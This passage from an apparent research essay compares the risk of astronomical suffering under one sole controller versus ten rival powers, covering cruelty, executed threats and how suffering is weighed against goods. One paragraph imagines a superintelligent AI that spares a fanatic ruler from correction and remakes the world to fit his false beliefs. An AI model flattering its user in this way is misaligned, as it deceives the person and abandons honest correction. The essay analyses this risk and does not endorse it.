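Rivals might halve cruelty by deterring a cruel power, overthrowing it or paying it to stop. Recent history is not very encouraging. North Korea's economy is only about $30 billion, but the country can do so much damage that nobody intervenes to help its people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that advanced AI or settlement in space could make defence even easier. Other powers may also care too little about distant victims, especially if they doubt that digital minds can suffer. Fanatics might then hold a small part of the universe permanently.

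Such a world could still be dreadful because, according to the same work, fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. If we lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 5% of resources to 0.5%, dividing power makes catastrophe more likely. A sole controller still has a 1% chance of causing one. With ten powers, the chance that at least one is cruel is nearly 10%, and the threats in the example raise the chance of catastrophe to about 14%. Most of these catastrophes would be about a tenth the size of the one a cruel sole controller would cause.

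The tiny figures in the table also depend heavily on the powers' risks being independent, but ideologies spread. At communism's peak, communist states contained more than a third of humanity. If a single cruel ideology had a one in a thousand chance of taking over all ten powers, the chance of passing 5% would be about 0.1%. That is roughly five million times as high as 2 in 10 billion, but still only a tenth of the sole controller's 1%. Division would still make the extreme case rarer, but by far less than the table suggests.

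Extremes matter even to people who care only about averages. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the 266 million deaths. If future suffering is as unevenly distributed, a few very rare outcomes could make up most of the average, and an estimate that missed one of them would be far too low.

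### How much value could threats destroy?

How bad an outcome is overall depends on how heavily suffering weighs against good things, as well as on the share of resources that goes to each. In a note to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that threats that are carried out use up 1% of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, even the worst possible threats reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the value of the future is certain to be negative.

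If a perfect future has a value of 100, threats that use 1% of resources leave 99 points of good. If bads and goods weigh the same, the threats also produce 1 point of bad, for a total of 98. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the threats produce 100 points of bad, for a total of −1.

More generally, if a share *s* of resources goes to producing the worst things possible, and bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the total falls to zero when

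*s* = 1/(1 + *w*).

If goods and bads are weighted equally, half of all resources would have to go to creating suffering to cancel out the good. If bads weigh ten times as much, about 9% is enough, and if they weigh 1,000 times as much, 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to the cruel controller, who spends 10% of all resources on cruelty. If that cruelty is as bad as the worst threats, the total is 80 when goods and bads have equal weight, and −910 when bads weigh 100 times as much.

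With that heavier weight, one cruel power among ten, or one round of executed threats, is enough to bring an otherwise perfect future to −1. The chance that the future is worse than nothing is therefore about 14% with ten powers and 1% with a sole controller. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a future that was bad on balance would have reason to prefer the sole controller, but if their main concern was avoiding −910, they would prefer the ten powers.

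The choice also depends on whether there is a limit to how bad suffering can make the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider some views on which goods and bads count separately and each has a limit. On such a view, they expect a future society with executed threats to reach both limits, so the good could at best cancel the bad. If 1% of resources were enough to reach the limit on bads, a cruel controller who used 10% would do no more harm than one round of threats. Divided power would then look much worse, because it makes reaching that limit about 14 times as likely. If bads have no limit, the extra suffering the controller causes counts in full. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should be highly uncertain about which kind of view is correct.

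Their figures also assume that everything else goes as well as possible. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5–10% of what it could be. If threats consumed 1% of resources and the other 99% produced a tenth of the good they could, there would be only 9.9 points of good to set against the threats. The future would then be negative if bads weighed ten times as much as goods. MacAskill's guess is an average over many possible futures, so this doesn't describe what he expects in any particular one. But it suggests that threats could outweigh the good even on views that give suffering only moderate extra weight.

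### Cruelty and coercion

The calculations so far have treated a unit of resources spent on cruelty as equal to a unit spent on carrying out a threat. But people who spend resources on cruelty would want different things from people who carry out threats.

A threatener wants a concession, so it has reason to devote as few resources as it can to carrying out the threat, and to stop if the target agrees to terms. A cruel controller wants the suffering itself, so his only reason to limit the resources he devotes to it is to have more for other things he enjoys. An executed threat could therefore be brief, while a cruel controller's victims might suffer for as long as he ruled. This difference would disappear if the threatener had handed the job to a machine that couldn't be turned off, or if the target no longer existed and so couldn't concede.

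How much a cruel controller would spend on causing suffering depends on what he wanted. A sadist who liked to watch his victims could watch only so many, so he might spend far less than 10% of all resources. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most malevolent people probably have fairly self-centred and opportunistic preferences, but fanatics might never be satisfied. After defeating every enemy, they could compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new traitors, as Mao's followers did in the Cultural Revolution.

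However, a threatener has reason to make the harm as bad as possible by the target's values. If the target cares most about suffering, the threatener will look for the way to cause the most suffering per unit of resources. A sadist might instead want human victims he can recognise, or particular enemies, even if the same resources could cause more suffering another way.

This could reverse the result of the example. If a unit of resources spent on executed threats caused ten times as much suffering as a unit spent on cruelty, threats that consumed 1% of resources would be as bad as cruelty that consumed 10%. Since such threats have a 5% chance of occurring, an outcome as bad as the cruel controller would be five times as likely in the divided world as in the unified one, and average suffering would be six times as high. To push the total past the 5% line by themselves, threats would have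 to cause just over five times as much suffering per unit as cruelty.

A factor of ten seems possible if we compare a threatener with a sadist who has particular tastes, but unlikely if we compare it with a fanatic trying to maximise his enemies' pain, since he would look for the same efficient methods. A threatener would look for those methods only if its target cared about suffering. If the target cared most about ancient forests, the worst threat would be to burn the forests.

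Threats and a cruel sole controller also call for different remedies. A target can give in to a threat, or perhaps deflect it with a surrogate goal. Nobody can buy off a cruel sole controller, because he already has everything they could offer. In a divided world, neighbours could pay a cruel power to stop, and according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, malevolent people would probably be easier to buy out than fanatics. This is one way division might halve cruelty, but the payments would also give other powers a reason to be cruel, or to pretend to be.

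Cruel people may also be more willing to make threats. Althaus and Baumann cite a study of criminal offenders, 45% of whom had convictions for robbery or extortion. Antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among them as in a comparison group. Another study linked Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to the use of threats at work. Keeping such people out of power could therefore reduce both dangers.

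Threats from cruel powers may also be unusually hard to settle, because a target has little reason to give in to someone it doesn't trust to stop. More threats might therefore be carried out in a divided world with a few cruel powers than in one with the same number of merely selfish ones.

### The case for unity

Supporters of unity can object that the example makes a sole controller as likely to be cruel as any other power, when people might be able to choose what kind of controller they get. A world federation could have courts and elections, and could screen candidates for high office with the cheat-proof tests for malevolence that Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop. If these precautions lowered the chance of cruelty to 0.1%, the average share of resources spent on cruelty would be 0.01%, and the chance of that share exceeding 5% would be 0.1%. The average share for ten powers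 with threats would be 15 times as high.

A decent controller could also stop cruelty everywhere. In a divided world, nine decent powers might be unable to stop a tenth from tormenting people or simulated minds, because they couldn't break its defences, and they would still face threats from one another. This contrast is the strongest reason for someone who cares about suffering to share Clifton's first impression that a single dominant actor would be safer.

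MacAskill was surprised by how many people told him that even a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of ending up close to the best possible future. On this view, a ruler with superintelligent advisers would work out what was truly valuable and come to want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, partly because a ruler could choose advisers who shared his beliefs and limit them to carrying out his plans.

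A fanatic who gained sole power would be especially likely to hold on to false beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that served his wishes might spare him that pain and change the world to fit his beliefs. The argument for unified power is therefore much stronger for a well-designed federation than for whoever happens to win.

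### The case for fearing concentrated power more

Those who fear concentrated power can reply that nobody may get the chance to design the controller. Most fanatics who gained power seem to have done so by leading violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. They wanted total victory and had few scruples about how to achieve it. If a struggle for control of everything favours such people, its winner is more likely to be cruel than the leader of an ordinary power.

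The difference wouldn't have to be large. In the example, ten powers with threats spend an average of 0.15% of resources on suffering. A sole controller would match that average if its chance of being cruel were 1.5% instead of 1%. If that chance were 10%, the average would be 1%, nearly seven times as high as for the ten powers, and there would be a 10% chance of more than 5% of resources going to suffering.

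Even a well-designed federation could turn cruel, because it would need the means to stop any challenge to its supremacy, and a later ruler could inherit them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily because it already has much of the machinery of control, whereas a democracy would first have to lose its checks and balances. Suppose a federation had a one in a thousand chance of falling to a cruel ruler each century, and no cruel ruler ever lost power. The chance of its having fallen would be about 1% after ten centuries and nearly 10% after a hundred. Threats in a divided world would accumulate too, but the powers that survived one disaster could still change how they dealt with one another.

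The strongest argument for dividing power may be that rival powers can learn from a threat that somebody carried out, and can agree on better rules or adopt surrogate goals before the next one. Nobody could make a cruel sole controller do the same.

Supporters of unity also have to consider the risks before it arrives. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that in January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that transformative AI would be multipolar at 74%, up from 67% the previous August. If it is multipolar, anyone who wanted a single controller would first have to persuade or defeat several capable rivals, who could make threats of their own in the meantime.
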